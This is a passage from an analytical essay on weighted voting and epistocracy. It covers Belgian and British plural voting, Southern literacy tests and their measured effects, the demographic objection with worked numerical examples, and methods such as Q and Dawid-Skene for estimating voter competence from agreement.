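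The winners' next change to the franchise is better evidence of self-interest. In April 1895, the Parliament elected under plural voting passed the *Loi relative à la formation des listes des électeurs communaux*, which set the franchise for local elections. Voters had to meet the Senate's conditions, including a minimum age of 30 instead of the lower house's 25, and to have lived in the commune for three years. The law also gave some fathers of families another vote based on tax or property, so a man could have four votes. People who had gained power partly through extra votes thus gave more extra votes to people with property. This was not quite rent-seeking, because it concerned votes rather than money, but it made rent-seeking easier.

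Landa and Pevnick also warn that weighted voting can lead to unrest. A candidate can win even though most people publicly voted for someone else, which gives the loser's supporters reason to take their case outside the electoral system. Belgian workers held general strikes against plural voting in 1902 and 1913, which gives the warning some support, though neither strike ended the system.

### Britain before 1948

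British plural voting grew out of old property rules rather than a single plan. Before 1918, a man could vote in every constituency where he qualified, for example by owning land there. George Shaw-Lefevre, a member of Parliament, told the Commons in 1892 that he had five votes and had heard of a clergyman who cast forty in one general election. Graduates of certain universities also elected their own members. Parliaments long dominated by landowners set these criteria, and local officials applied them by checking property values and lists of degrees.

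The property votes favoured the Conservatives and their allies, together known as Unionists, but the size of the advantage is uncertain. In Hansard (1910), the official record of parliamentary debates, a supporter of abolition counted 69 English county seats where voters qualified by ownership outnumbered the Conservative majority. These seats had more than 156,000 such voters and combined majorities of just under 80,000. He admitted that any estimate of the effect on results was conjectural.

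His count overstates the effect. Some of these owners lived in the constituency and would probably have kept a vote there, and not all of them voted Conservative. If three quarters did, as one estimate of the time assumed, and all the owners turned out, removing them would have cut the combined majorities by 78,000, nearly the whole total. But it would have overturned the result only in seats where they numbered at least twice the majority. A Liberal count limited to owners who lived elsewhere found 25 seats that they could have decided. The headquarters of both parties reportedly agreed that plural voting had won the Unionists 29 seats in December 1910, an election that left the two main parties almost level.

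The parties argued about plural voting with these seats in mind. In the debate recorded in Hansard's *Plural Voting Bill*, an opponent of abolition said 500,000 votes were at stake and accused the government of fearing the voters' verdict. Hansard also records a supporter saying that Halford Mackinder, a Unionist, had objected that the bill would cost his party three seats in Scotland. The supporter took this as proof of "purely electioneering motives", though the Liberals who wanted abolition stood to gain the same seats.

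The *Representation of the People Act* (1918) kept votes for graduates and for people who occupied business premises worth at least £10 a year, but limited each person to two votes in a general election. Hansard (1926) gives 217,511 business electors and 51,357 university electors for England and Wales, although the minister did not know how many of them also had a vote where they lived. Local parties still saw an advantage in these votes in 1945, when the Conservative association in Holborn, central London, sent business voters a circular that wrongly told them they had to register through the association (Hansard, *Electoral Register Business Vote*).

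The university seats come closer to a test of Mill's proposal, because their criterion was education. History Today's *One Election Too Many* traces them to 1603, when James I gave Oxford and Cambridge two seats each. At the time of the debate in Hansard (1948), 228,769 graduates elected 12 of the 640 members. Each university member represented about 19,000 electors, a third of the usual number, so a graduate's university vote was worth about three ordinary votes. Graduates could also vote at home, which gave them roughly four times the influence of a neighbour without a degree.

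James Chuter Ede, the Labour home secretary who introduced the bill to abolish these seats, argued that their electors had shown no special wisdom. Oxford rejected Robert Peel after he supported Catholic emancipation, which opened Parliament to Catholics. Cambridge dropped Lord Palmerston when he backed the Reform Bill of 1832, and Oxford dropped William Gladstone in 1865 after he called for a wider franchise. Thirteen of the 19 professors who voted supported Peel, and professors favoured Gladstone by 24 to 10, but the much larger number of other graduates outvoted them. In all three cases, graduates voted against a man who wanted to extend political rights, which fits the rent-seeking argument if exclusive political rights count as a benefit.

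Ede chose his examples to win a debate, and they were old. Osbert Peake, a Conservative, dismissed them in the exchange recorded in Hansard's *Clause I Constituencies and Electors* as "very stale extracts" from a biographical dictionary. He saw nothing undemocratic in extra representation for "the best educated section of our people", and noted that Labour gave trade unions special weight in its own conferences. More recent examples also support him. According to Wonkhe, a higher education website, Eleanor Rathbone won a seat for the combined English universities in 1929 as an independent and campaigned for family allowances, which were not aimed at graduates. The University of Wales, which had its own seat from 1918, never elected a Conservative.

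Labour's decision to abolish the seats was also open to suspicion. A conference of the parties had agreed in 1944 to keep them, and several future Labour ministers voted that year against an attempt to remove them. After winning the 1945 election, Labour argued that the agreement had bound only the previous Parliament. Winston Churchill, leading the opposition, replied that one side should not impose electoral rules on the other. He also conceded that barely a quarter of a million votes out of 34 million still departed from "one man, one vote".

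### Literacy tests in the American South

The Southern states took votes away instead of adding them, but Landa and Pevnick treat this as the extreme form of weighted voting, with a weight of zero for those excluded. From 1890, conventions dominated by white politicians wrote literacy requirements into state constitutions. Many white men could not read either, so Mississippi included an "understanding" clause, which let a man who could not read register if he could explain a passage of the constitution that an official read to him. The official decided whether his explanation was good enough.

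Louisiana used a more direct exemption. Its constitution of 1898 excused a man from the literacy and property requirements if he, his father or his grandfather had been entitled to vote on 1 January 1867, before Black men in the state had the vote. The Supreme Court noted in Louisiana v. United States (1965) that the Black share of the state's registered voters fell from 44.8% in 1896 to 4.0% in 1900. The Court struck down such "grandfather clauses" in 1915, and in 1921 Louisiana replaced its own with a test that required applicants to interpret a section of the state or federal constitution.

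For decades officials hardly needed this test, because a primary closed to Black voters decided most elections. After the Supreme Court banned white primaries in 1944, more Black citizens registered, and in the 1950s segregationists urged registrars to apply the test. The 1965 case concerned 21 parishes, Louisiana's equivalent of counties, where registrars had applied it. State law let a registrar choose the section, decide whether the test was written or oral, and judge the answer without any objective standard. The courts found that registrars had used this discretion to keep qualified Black citizens off the rolls, and the Supreme Court called the requirement "not a test but a trap". The lower court described a registrar who accepted "FRDUM FOOF SPETGH" from a white applicant as an interpretation of the clause on free speech.

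A registrar who chooses the questions can favour some applicants even if the marking is honest. Suppose two equally able applicants would each pass 95% of the time on a short, plain section and 20% of the time on a long one about municipal debt. A registrar who gives the first applicant the short section and the second the long one can mark both answers correctly and still admit the first nearly five times as often. The pass rates then look like evidence that the first applicant's group knows more. An outsider could detect the bias only by seeing which questions each person received.

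Louisiana introduced a more objective citizenship test in 1962, but the courts stopped 21 parishes from using it until they had re-registered all their voters. Most white voters were already registered and would never have had to take the new test, so using it without re-registration would have preserved the results of the earlier, unfair test.

The Voting Rights Act of 1965 suspended literacy tests in states and counties that used them and where fewer than half of voting-age residents had registered or voted in the 1964 presidential election. Congress extended the suspension to the whole country in 1970 and made it permanent in 1975.

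### Measured effects on schools and spending

The best evidence on what happens to people who lose their votes comes from the American South. *Suffrage, Schooling, and Sorting in the Post-Bellum U.S. South* (Naidu 2012) compares neighbouring counties on opposite sides of state borders. Such counties tend to have similar soil, crops and populations, but their states adopted voting restrictions at different times or not at all. If turnout falls after one state adopts a restriction but doesn't fall across the border, the restriction is the most likely cause.

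Naidu estimates that poll taxes and literacy tests each reduced overall turnout by 8 to 22% and raised the vote share of the Democrats, then the party of white supremacy in the South, by 1 to 7%. The restrictions also reduced the number of teachers per child in Black schools by 10 to 23%, with no significant effect on white schools. Using a model of the farm economy, he estimates that Black workers as a group lost the equivalent of at least 15% of their annual income and that landowners gained about 12%. The income estimates depend on the model, while the fall in teachers comes directly from school records. The findings closely fit the rent-seeking argument, because public services for the excluded group got worse and people who kept the vote benefited.

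Cascio and Washington (2014), in *Valuing the Vote*, studied the reverse change, asking whether counties with large Black populations received more money from their state governments after the literacy tests ended. They used a triple difference, which compares the change in funding between counties with large and small Black populations, and then compares that gap between states that had used tests and Southern states that had not. A comparison before and after 1965 would mislead because public spending was rising everywhere, and comparing only the two kinds of county would mislead because federal anti-poverty programmes were expanding at the same time. To take an invented example, if state funding per head rose by $30 more in heavily Black counties than in other counties in the states with tests, and by $10 more in the Southern states without them, the estimated effect would be $20.

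Over twenty years, turnout and state transfers both rose more in counties with larger Black populations in the former test states than would be expected from the comparison states. The method cannot fully separate the effect of ending the tests from the effects of the Act's other provisions, such as federal supervision of elections, which mostly applied in the same states. It also measures money sent to counties, some of which may have gone to white residents. Still, the two studies cover different periods and opposite changes in the franchise, and both find that public money shifted toward those with votes.

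Naidu's finding about teachers also matters for interpreting test scores. With fewer teachers, fewer Black children learned to read well, so more would later fail even an honest literacy test. In Gaston County v. United States (1969), the Supreme Court refused to let a North Carolina county reinstate its test, even with impartial marking, because the county had given Black children inferior schools. When those who can vote also control the schools, they can influence who meets the criterion a generation later.

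### Whether honest schemes would do better

Defenders of weighted voting can reasonably reply that the Southern tests were never honest attempts to measure competence. An official who wanted to find informed voters would not have excused men because their grandfathers could vote, or accepted "FRDUM FOOF SPETGH" as an answer. Published questions, anonymous marking and the same test for everyone would have removed most of the registrar's discretion. Defenders can fairly say that the Southern evidence discredits rigged tests but leaves open what an honest one would do.

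The reply is weaker against Naidu, Cascio and Washington. They estimate the effects of losing the vote, and a legislator who wants to stay in office has the same reason to neglect people without votes whether they lost them through fraud or failed a fair test. The size of the effects is harder to generalise to plural voting, which leaves everyone at least one vote, because Black Southerners had almost no votes and faced a hostile white majority.

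Belgium and Britain answer part of the reply, because their criteria were fairly objective and there is no sign that officials applied them dishonestly on anything like the Southern scale. Even so, a Parliament elected by taxpayers rewarded property, and its successor added another property vote. But a defender can also object that property was never a good measure of competence. Mill had found that people who wanted unequal votes wanted them to favour property, and both countries' laws largely confirm this. Only the Belgian education votes and the British university seats tested weighting by education. Belgian election results do not separate the educated from the propertied, and the university seats made up less than 2% of the Commons. Neither case has a spending estimate comparable to those for the South. Belgium and Britain show that the people choosing a criterion tend to protect their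 own side, but provide little direct evidence that educated voters enrich themselves.

Some defenders propose selecting people for public spirit as well as knowledge. Landa and Pevnick doubt this would work, because everyone would have an incentive to appear virtuous, and even fairly virtuous people might give in to temptation once they had power. They put somewhat more trust in outside constraints, such as a free press and leaders' fear of revolt, but do not expect these to remove the problem.

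In these three cases, the more weight a scheme gave to the people it favoured, the harder it was to undo. In Britain, ordinary voters vastly outnumbered the extra votes, so a party with a Commons majority could abolish the extra votes by an ordinary act. Belgian men with one vote held a minority of all votes and could not vote the system out without help from some of the people it favoured. Ending it took 26 years, two more general strikes and a world war. Black Southerners had so few votes that change had to come from protest, the federal courts and Congress, about 75 years after Mississippi wrote its clause.

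## Why a fair knowledge test can still select worse voters

Suppose a country sets an honest test for its voters, without the discretion that let Southern registrars cheat. The philosopher Jason Brennan, who defends epistocracy, has proposed such an exam. *Finding the Epistocrats* quotes him as saying it would screen out people who are "badly misinformed or ignorant about the election" or who lack basic knowledge of social science.

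Brennan (2011), in *The Right to a Competent Electorate*, argues for restricting the vote by comparing voters to juries. If jurors convict a man without listening to the evidence, he can reasonably reject the verdict, even if most other juries pay attention. Voters also impose serious decisions on people by force, so Brennan thinks citizens have a similar right to competent voters. He adds that restricting the vote would probably lead to better decisions. The demographic objection challenges this last claim, and it applies even if the test is honest and measures knowledge perfectly.

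### Estlund's demographic objection

Estlund, in *Why Not Epistocracy?* (2003), accepts Mill's claim that education improves political judgement, and agrees that a well-educated population tends to rule more wisely than a badly educated one. But he denies that a country would therefore be better ruled if it gave extra votes to its educated members. Those members may also be more likely than others to have traits that make their votes worse, and these could cancel out the benefit of education. For example, if the people who sought education were more racist than others and remained so after graduating, their racism might undo that benefit.

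Unlike the rent-seeking argument, this objection does not depend on anyone voting selfishly. A committee of car owners can sincerely try to serve bus passengers and still put the stops in the wrong places. Estlund treats selfish voting as a special case that does harm only when the educated are unrepresentative, for example mostly rich or mostly male.

One remedy is to give the extra votes only to a representative subset of the educated, with the right proportions of each race, class and sex. Estlund points out that a critic could then object that the subset is unrepresentative in religion or sexual orientation. The authorities could check and correct for these too. But they could not easily check for what Estlund calls "latent" features, such as whether the group contains too many racists. Nor could they correct for "conjectural" features that nobody has thought of. As an example, he imagines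 that educated people are more sexually frustrated than others and that this makes them rule puritanically.

Estlund does not claim that any of these features exist. He thinks political power needs a justification that no one can reasonably reject. Given the history of privileged groups ruling others, he thinks people can reasonably suspect the educated of some hidden bias, and that this suspicion is enough to defeat the scheme. But someone who cares only about results will want to know whether the people who pass the test would actually vote better.

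### Helpful knowledge and worse voters

Ingham and Wiens, in *Demographic Objections to Epistocracy* (2021), address that question with an analogy from medicine. Statins lower a person's risk of heart disease, but those who take them can still have a higher risk than those who don't, because people usually start taking statins when their risk is already high.

Political knowledge could work the same way. Some earlier factor *F*, such as a wealthy upbringing, makes a person more likely to acquire political knowledge *C*. It also gives the person some other attribute *A*, such as an attitude to taxes. Both *C* and *A* affect the person's vote *V*, so the causal diagram has two paths, *F* → *C* → *V* and *F* → *A* → *V*. *F* is called a confounder because it affects knowledge and also affects the vote through *A*. A test that selects people for *C* therefore also selects them for *A*, even if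 the examiners don't know about *A*. This distortion is called selection bias.

In this invented example, half of the 1,000 voters are strong partisans. Partisans enjoy politics, so 80% of them know enough to pass the test, compared with 20% of the others.

| Voters | Number | Share who vote for the better option |
|---|---|---|
| Partisans who pass | 400 | 40% |
| Partisans who fail | 100 | 30% |
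| Non-partisans who pass | 100 | 75% |
| Non-partisans who fail | 400 | 65% |
| **Everyone who passes** | **500** | **47%** |
| **Everyone who fails** | **500** | **58%** |
| **Whole electorate** | **1,000** | **52.5%** |

Knowledge raises the chance of voting for the better option by ten percentage points among both partisans and non-partisans, yet people who pass the test are 11 points less likely to vote for it than people who fail. The better option wins by 525 to 475 if everyone votes, but loses by 265 to 235 if only those who pass may vote. Plural voting does less damage, since the better option still gets 50.7% when each person who passes has two votes, though it gets just under half when they have three.

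Teaching everybody what the test covers would raise the better option's share to 57.5%, even though giving power to those who already know it worsens the result.

Let *k* be the benefit of knowledge, *g* the gap in accuracy between non-partisans and partisans who know equally much, and *s*₁ and *s*₀ the shares of partisans among those who pass and those who fail. The people who pass vote worse whenever

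*g*(*s*₁ − *s*₀) > *k*.

In the table, *g* is 35 points and the shares are 0.8 and 0.2, which gives 21 points against a benefit of 10. If partisans made up 60% of those who pass and 40% of those who fail, the left side would be 7 points and the test would select slightly better voters. Measuring *g* and *k* in a real election would require knowing which option was better. Ingham and Wiens note that defenders of epistocracy understandably avoid basing their case on claims about which option is better.

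### Unequal opportunity and partisan motive

People differ in their opportunities to learn. Ingham and Wiens imagine a country where members of one race pass an economics test more often because they have had better access to universities. Party A is the better choice at the next election, and Party B has a history of encouraging racial division. In the familiar version, members of the advantaged race are prejudiced and therefore favour Party B.

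But the people who pass can vote worse without being prejudiced. Perhaps members of the other race distrust Party B because of its past and would vote against it whatever its policies this year. Or more of them may work in unionised jobs and support Party A out of loyalty to the labour movement. In either case, they are more likely to vote correctly, but for reasons unrelated to what makes Party A better. The test reduces their numbers among voters, so the result gets worse.

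Equal opportunities to learn would not solve the problem, because people also differ in how much they want to know. One vote almost never decides an election, so studying the candidates brings an ordinary citizen little practical benefit. Ingham and Wiens suggest that many people who study them anyway want to confirm opinions they already hold, or to win arguments. Apathetic citizens might be more willing to change their minds, but they have no reason to look anything up. A test of basic facts about the parties would therefore select for partisanship.

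A partisan motive can lower accuracy in two ways. It can make people read so selectively that they become worse at recognising the better option, whichever it is. Or it can merely incline them towards one party, which does harm only when the other party is better. Ingham and Wiens count both as reasons for doubt and conclude that there is no reason to expect the people who pass to vote better on average. Brennan interprets the demographic objection as the stronger claim that they would vote worse.

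Even the weaker conclusion may be too strong if the bias is a fixed lean towards one party. Suppose the partisans in the table lean towards Party B. The people who pass then vote 11 points worse than the others when Party A is better, but an equally strong lean makes them vote 31 points better when Party B is. If each party deserves to win half the time, the average is a ten-point advantage, which is exactly the benefit of knowledge. Someone who doesn't know which way the lean goes could therefore still expect the test to help a little. But the errors would not average out if one party were better for 30 years, and selective reading lowers accuracy whichever party is better. The demographic objection is therefore strongest if knowledgeable people reason worse about politics.

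### What knowledge tests pick up

Surveys of political knowledge in the United States find large and persistent differences between groups. Brennan (2020), in *The Demographic Objection to Democracy*, says that white people tend to know more than Black people, the rich more than the poor, the employed more than the unemployed and men more than women, at least on the questions these surveys ask. *Rethinking the Epistemic Case against Epistocracy* reports similar gaps by race and sex, and attributes them partly to unequal access to schools and workplaces where people learn about politics, and partly to expectations about who ought to follow it. These gaps show that knowledge is not spread at random, which is a necessary condition for selection bias, but they are not evidence that the groups who know more vote worse.

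The gaps also depend on what the examiners ask. Gibbons (2022), in *Is Epistocracy Irrational?*, describes several short scales that researchers use. One has 17 items, including a question about the share of Congress needed to override a presidential veto. Another has five multiple-choice questions about recent news, and an Italian study used three questions about the country's president and lower house. A question about how to appeal against a refused benefit claim would also test political knowledge, but would probably favour different people.

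*Rethinking the Epistemic Case against Epistocracy* gives two reasons to doubt that better questions would remove the gaps. First, the people who designed the existing surveys already knew about social disadvantage and wanted valid measures, so official examiners would be unlikely to do better. Second, once votes depended on a test, people with money could pay for coaching.

Scoring can create a gap between people who know the same amount. Suppose two people take a test of ten questions with four possible answers each, and both know six answers. One guesses the remaining four, and the other writes "don't know". If the pass mark is seven, the guesser passes 68% of the time and the other person always fails. If men guess more readily than women, such a test will exaggerate how much more men know. Requiring everyone to answer every question would remove the guessers' advantage but also let more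 people pass by luck.

These choices affect research as well as exams. Héroux-Legault suggests in *The Impact of Political Knowledge on the Voting Decision* that scholars still disagree about how knowledge affects votes partly because they measure knowledge differently and control for different confounders.

### Knowledge and partisanship

Hannon (2022), in *Are knowledgeable voters better voters?*, argues that the people who know most about politics also tend to be the most partisan, and that strong partisan identity corrupts their thinking. Much of the evidence comes from experiments by Charles Taber and Milton Lodge, which Gibbons reviews. The more knowledgeable half of their participants were keener to seek out arguments for their own side and spent more effort attacking arguments against it. Their opinions also became more extreme.

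Gibbons, who defends epistocracy, accepts that moderately knowledgeable people are generally less rational about politics than people who know less. He replies that the experiments are weak evidence about experts. Knowing how many votes override a veto puts someone in the top half of a sample, but it would not qualify them for the council of specialists that some epistocrats would allow to veto harmful laws. Some evidence suggests that the best-informed people resist partisan influence better than others, but Gibbons concedes that nobody has shown that such specialists reason more rationally. His reply is also a weaker defence of a mass examination, which would give the vote to roughly the kind of people in the experiments.

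He also argues that partisanship may drive both the learning and the biased reasoning, in which case knowledge itself does no harm. That is probably true, but partisanship would then be the kind of confounder that Ingham and Wiens have in mind. The table assumes that knowledge helps everybody, and the test still selects worse voters.

More damagingly, he argues that less knowledgeable people may not be any fairer. Taber and Lodge warned against treating them as principled moderates, because their opinions were about as extreme as those of the best informed. They defended their views less, apparently because they lacked the motivation and the ability. On some issues, the two groups did not differ in bias. Changing one's mind is also not always a virtue. Less informed voters respond more to the economy, but often only to its state just before the election.

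The evidence therefore supports part of the table. Knowledgeable people seem to be more partisan, and partisans seem to reason with more bias. But the experiments measured how people handled arguments, not whether they voted for the better option, so they cannot show whether the harm from bias exceeds the benefit of knowledge.

Gibbons suggests looking for people who are both well informed and resistant to bias. If examiners could measure bias accurately, this would deal with selective reading. But candidates would have the same incentive to fake open-mindedness as to fake public spirit. And other differences between those who pass and those who fail, such as class or occupation, would remain.

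### Unselfish voters

Brennan (2018) replies in *Does the Demographic Objection to Epistocracy Succeed?* that the objection depends on questionable assumptions about how people behave. According to Ingham and Wiens, he thinks selfish voting is the most likely way for an advantaged group to harm others, but argues that voters on average do not vote selfishly.

If he is right about voters, he has a good answer to simple forms of the rent-seeking argument. But he has not answered the stories about distrust of Party B or loyalty to a union, in which nobody votes selfishly. He also has not answered Estlund, who assumes good will from the start and worries about what well-meaning people do not know.

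People can also partly control what they do not know. *Rethinking the Epistemic Case against Epistocracy* describes an experiment by Jason Dana, Roberto Weber and Jason Xi Kuang in which one participant chose how to divide money with another. One option paid the chooser a little more but left the other person with very little. When the consequences were plain, people tended to give up the extra money. In another version, choosers did not know how their decision would affect the other person, but could find out for free by clicking a button. More people took the larger payment in this version, and most of those who acted selfishly never clicked.

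Voters who have benefited from an unfair school system could similarly avoid learning how it treats other families, while still thinking of themselves as fair. A knowledge exam might not detect this, since someone can know the facts about school funding and rarely think about them when voting. The experiment involved strangers and modest sums, so applying its result to elections is speculative, but the result is compatible with Brennan's claim that people do not set out to vote selfishly.

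### Reweighting within demographic groups

Brennan's other answer, which he calls government by simulated oracle, is to correct the demographics directly. Officials would survey citizens about their political preferences, demographics and knowledge, then estimate what the electorate would choose if its demographics stayed the same but everyone had a perfect knowledge score. For example, the preferences of well-informed Black women would stand in for those of all Black women. This keeps each group's share of power the same even if few of its members score well.

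This would fail for the 1,000 voters in the table if partisans were equally common in every race, sex and income group and officials recorded only those characteristics. In each group, 80% of the well-informed people would be partisans, so officials would predict that a fully informed electorate would give the better option 47%, when the true figure is 57.5%. Reweighting by race, sex and income would change nothing, because partisans would be overrepresented among the well-informed to the same degree in every group. If officials also recorded partisanship and weighted for it, they would get the right figure.

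Reweighting therefore works for the traits that officials measure. Landa and Pevnick argue that if a scheme gives more weight to the best-informed Catholics, for example, whatever led them to learn more than other Catholics may also make them worse voters. Ingham and Wiens suggest that people may learn more because of ambition, personality or the enjoyment of being proved right. Surveys can measure some such traits, including partisanship, so officials could reweight for more than race and sex. But people would have an obvious reason to stop calling themselves partisans if they learned that doing so reduced their influence.

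Officials also have to choose which traits to correct for, and they can favour themselves in that choice too. A committee that thinks its own party's supporters are reasonable and the other party's are fanatical could sincerely correct for partisanship only among the other party's supporters.

### Pilots' examinations

Landa and Pevnick doubt that the demographic objection is decisive, because it seems to apply equally to exams for airline pilots. People who pass those exams might have other traits that make them fly badly, yet hardly anyone considers this a good argument against testing pilots. Political meritocrats since Plato have thought of ruling as a skill much like navigation.

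Ingham and Wiens answer a similar challenge with the example of engineers choosing between two designs for a bridge. Engineers differ from other people in sex, class and income, but these differences probably don't affect which design they judge to be stronger. The causal diagram therefore has no arrow from *A* to *V*. Some traits that go with engineering knowledge, such as conscientiousness, may even improve their judgement. The organisers can exclude any engineer who has a financial interest in one design.

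Pilots and voters also differ in what happens after the exam. An airline can watch its pilots fly and ground those who fly badly, and everyone agrees on what a crash is. If the exam selected reckless people, the accident record would eventually show it. Landa and Pevnick themselves say that the objection is strongest when nobody can reward people for overcoming their biases or reconsider their selection in light of their performance. This describes voters well, because the ballot is secret, so nobody can check how those who passed the exam have voted, and people would disagree about which votes were mistakes.

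The comparison with pilots therefore works better for forecasting the number of bus passengers, which can be checked against a later count, than for choosing a mayor, where class, religion and friendships influence voters' judgement.

### The enfranchisement lottery

The philosopher Claudio López-Guerra has proposed an "enfranchisement lottery", which avoids selection bias altogether. Before each election, officials draw a random sample of citizens. Only these citizens can vote in that election, and they receive training first.

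Random selection breaks the link between knowledge and the other traits. If the sample is large and everyone in it takes part, its members differ from the rest of the population only in having been trained. In the example, half of them would be partisans, as in the electorate, and if the training taught them everything in the test, 57.5% would vote for the better option. Ingham and Wiens accept that this version escapes their objection, provided the training improves votes on average. Participation would have to be compulsory or well paid, because otherwise partisans would be more likely to turn up.

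Brennan endorses the lottery but describes it as ending with an exam, which Ingham and Wiens say is absent from López-Guerra's version. The exam brings selection bias back. Suppose everyone learns the material, but 90% of the partisans prepare well enough to pass and only 60% of the others do. The exam then lowers the share voting for the better option from 57.5% to 54%, even though it removes only people who did badly on it. The 54% is still higher than the 52.5% without any training.

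The lottery has a different weakness in its training. Ingham and Wiens mention that the agencies running it may put their own biases into the briefing materials. They raise this as a problem for the version with an exam, but it also applies to the version without one. A biased examiner can favour people who already agree with him, whereas a biased teacher can bring even a representative sample round to his opinion. The trainees would then share his errors, like the interns with a single teacher. Ingham and Wiens exclude this by assuming that the training improves votes on average, which someone would have to check in practice.

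People who are not drawn in the lottery also lose the chance to express their own needs by voting. A large random sample will include people in similar circumstances, so their interests are still represented, whereas those of a group that fails an exam might not be. Whether that is an adequate substitute for voting is a question about fairness.

### The same objection to ordinary elections

Defenders of epistocracy can raise the demographic objection against democracy too, because the people who vote are not a random sample of citizens either. Landa and Pevnick acknowledge that this may make voters' choices worse. Suppose 80% of the partisans in the table vote, but only half of the non-partisans do. The better option's share drops from 52.5% to about 49%, so it loses an ordinary election with equal votes and no exam. Higher turnout among the non-partisans would reverse the result.

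The argument also applies to proposals for extending the vote. In a country that has always restricted voting to people who pass a test, reformers might promise that universal suffrage would produce better decisions. Their opponents could reply that the new voters, whatever useful experience they brought, might also have traits that made their votes worse. Estlund accepts this. If someone defends rural votes by saying that country people have a special insight, he thinks a critic can reasonably answer that rural life may also bring limitations that cancel it out. He says the same of the claim that victims of injustice understand justice best.

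Ingham and Wiens likewise say that selection bias gives no reason to endorse universal suffrage. They think the bias still counts against epistocracy, because its defenders have no other serious argument for unequal votes. Equal votes can have other justifications, such as fairness or the claim that each person has to be heard. People who defend democracy only because it makes better decisions can't use those justifications. They need evidence about the voters a particular reform would add, just as Brennan needs evidence about the people who would pass his exam.

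## Estimating competence from agreement with other voters

Mulligan rejects examinations and educational qualifications as measures of political competence. He doubts that knowing how a bill becomes law makes anyone a better judge of policy, and he asks how an examiner should mark an economist with a doctorate who cannot find Iraq on a map. He would instead have a computer estimate each citizen's competence from past votes, without anyone specifying which votes were correct. If that worked, nobody would have to judge anyone's competence, and there would be no obvious way for an assigner's bias to affect the weights.

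The idea of estimating competence from agreement comes from Condorcet's theorem. Suppose Smith votes for A and 120 million other people vote for B. If voters judge independently and tend to do better than chance, B was almost certainly the right choice, which is evidence against Smith's competence. If the electorate had split evenly, his vote would be almost no evidence either way.

Grofman and Feld proposed a simple version in 1983, which scores voters by how often they sided with the majority. In *Beyond Condorcet*, Baharad, Goldberger and colleagues point out that this method can contradict itself, because weighting votes by these scores can change who should have won the past elections, while the scores themselves were calculated from the original results. Their own method, Q, repeats the calculation until the scores and the results are consistent.

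### The Q procedure

Q has four steps.

1. Give every voter a provisional competence, such as 0.6.
2. For each past election, calculate the probability that each option was correct. Bayes' rule combines the votes as it combined the doctors' recommendations to Jones.
3. Replace each voter's competence with the average probability, over all the elections, that his choice was correct.
4. Go back to step 2 with the new competences, and stop when they no longer change.

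Mulligan tries this on the eleven simulated elections with seven voters. Option A is correct every time, but the person running Q does not know that. In the first election, three people choose A and four choose B, so the odds that A is correct are 1.5³ ÷ 1.5⁴ = 0.67, which is a probability of 0.40. In the last election, six people choose A, and the probability is 0.88. After the first round, voter 7, the best of the seven, has an estimated competence of 0.61, only the fourth highest. Voter 7's estimate rises to 0.74 after the second round, the second highest, and to 0.87 after the third, the highest.

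| Voter | True competence | Times correct | Times in the majority | Q's final estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | 4 | 7 | 0.36 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 2 | 7 | 0.18 |
| 3 | 0.50 | 5 | 6 | 0.45 |
| 4 | 0.50 | 7 | 8 | 0.63 |
| 5 | 0.75 | 8 | 9 | 0.72 |
| 6 | 0.75 | 9 | 8 | 0.81 |
| 7 | 0.90 | 11 | 6 | 0.99 |

Ranking voters by their agreement with the majority would have put the two worst voters above the best one. Repeating the calculation corrects this. Equal votes give the right result in six of the eleven elections, and the weights from Q give it in all eleven.

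Mulligan tests the weights from a single simulated run on the same elections that produced them. The final estimates are almost exactly the share of elections that each voter got right, because Q had in effect come to use voter 7's votes, which were all correct, as the list of correct answers. If the same people voted in new elections, these weights would give the right result about 91% of the time, far more often than equal votes and about two percentage points less than weights based on the true competences. The weights therefore do improve on equal votes for this group, though another run of eleven elections would produce different weights.

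Baharad and colleagues ran much larger tests, with 10,000 simulated electorates for each setting. They drew competences evenly between 0 and 1, so almost half the voters were worse than a coin toss. Simple majority was right about 69% of the time. With a record of 100 issues and enough voters, scoring people by agreement with the majority raised this by about 21 percentage points, and Q added another four. With only ten issues, the gains were about 12 and three points. When the researchers excluded voters with competences below 0.1, simple majority also became almost certain to be right as the electorate grew, though more slowly than Q.

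Most of Q's remaining errors had a single cause. Every set of competences has a mirror image, in which a competence of 0.9 becomes 0.1 and the right and wrong answers swap, and the mirror image fits the votes equally well. Q chooses between the two by assuming that a unanimous vote is more likely to be right than wrong. If the voters only just meet that condition, Q can choose the mirror image and get every election wrong.

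### An older method from medicine

Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, had already addressed nearly the same problem for patient records. Several observers record the same facts about a patient, they sometimes disagree, and nobody knows the true answers. Dawid and Skene's method estimates each observer's error rates with the expectation-maximisation (EM) algorithm, a general technique for problems with missing information. Here it alternates between estimating the true answers and estimating the error rates. Q is another use of the same algorithm.

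Dawid and Skene's model can handle more than two answers. It gives each observer separate error rates for each true answer, so it can distinguish a doctor who misses a disease from one who diagnoses it too often. It also estimates how common each answer is. Q gives each voter a single competence and assumes that both options are equally likely beforehand.

Statisticians still use the model, including to score people who label text for language software. Pullin, Gurrin and Vukcevic (2023), in *Statistical Models for Repeated Categorical Ratings*, warn that the EM algorithm often returns probabilities of exactly 0 or 1, which are usually implausible. Their software therefore starts by assuming that raters are somewhat better than chance. This assumption is weak and has about as much influence as eight extra ratings, 60% of them correct. The estimate of 0.99 for voter 7, whose true competence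 is 0.90, shows the same tendency towards extremes.

Both methods assume that people err independently. That assumption matters more here than in Condorcet's theorem, because agreement is the only evidence of competence the methods use.

### A block that votes together

Suppose three of seven voters belong to one party, always vote alike, and are right 55% of the time. The other four vote independently, and each is right 70% of the time.

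With equal votes, the group is right 65.4% of the time. It is right if the party is right and at least one of the other four voters agrees, or if the party is wrong and all four oppose it. With the best possible weights, the group would be right 79.7% of the time. Those weights would give the three party members together less weight than any one independent voter, so the party would decide the result only when the independent voters were tied.

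Scoring voters by how often they side with the majority gives each party member a score of 88.75%, because party members are outvoted only when all four other voters oppose them. Each independent voter scores 63.25%. The resulting log-odds weights are 2.07 for each party member and 0.54 for each independent voter. The party's total weight is 6.2 and the independents' is 2.2, so the party decides every question alone, and the group's accuracy falls to 55%.

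Further rounds make the estimates worse. If the party decides every election, its members are always on the winning side, and the others agree with them only 52% of the time. Given a long record, the full Q procedure reaches the same result, even if it starts everyone at 0.6. It rates the three weakest voters as infallible and the four strongest as barely better than chance.

These three voters agree in every election, whereas three independent voters who were each right 55% of the time would all agree in only 26% of elections. Q cannot represent a shared party, so under Q the three can agree constantly only if they are always right or always wrong. A longer voting record would strengthen the false conclusion. The weak starting assumption that Pullin and colleagues use would lower the party's ratings to slightly below 100% but leave it in control.

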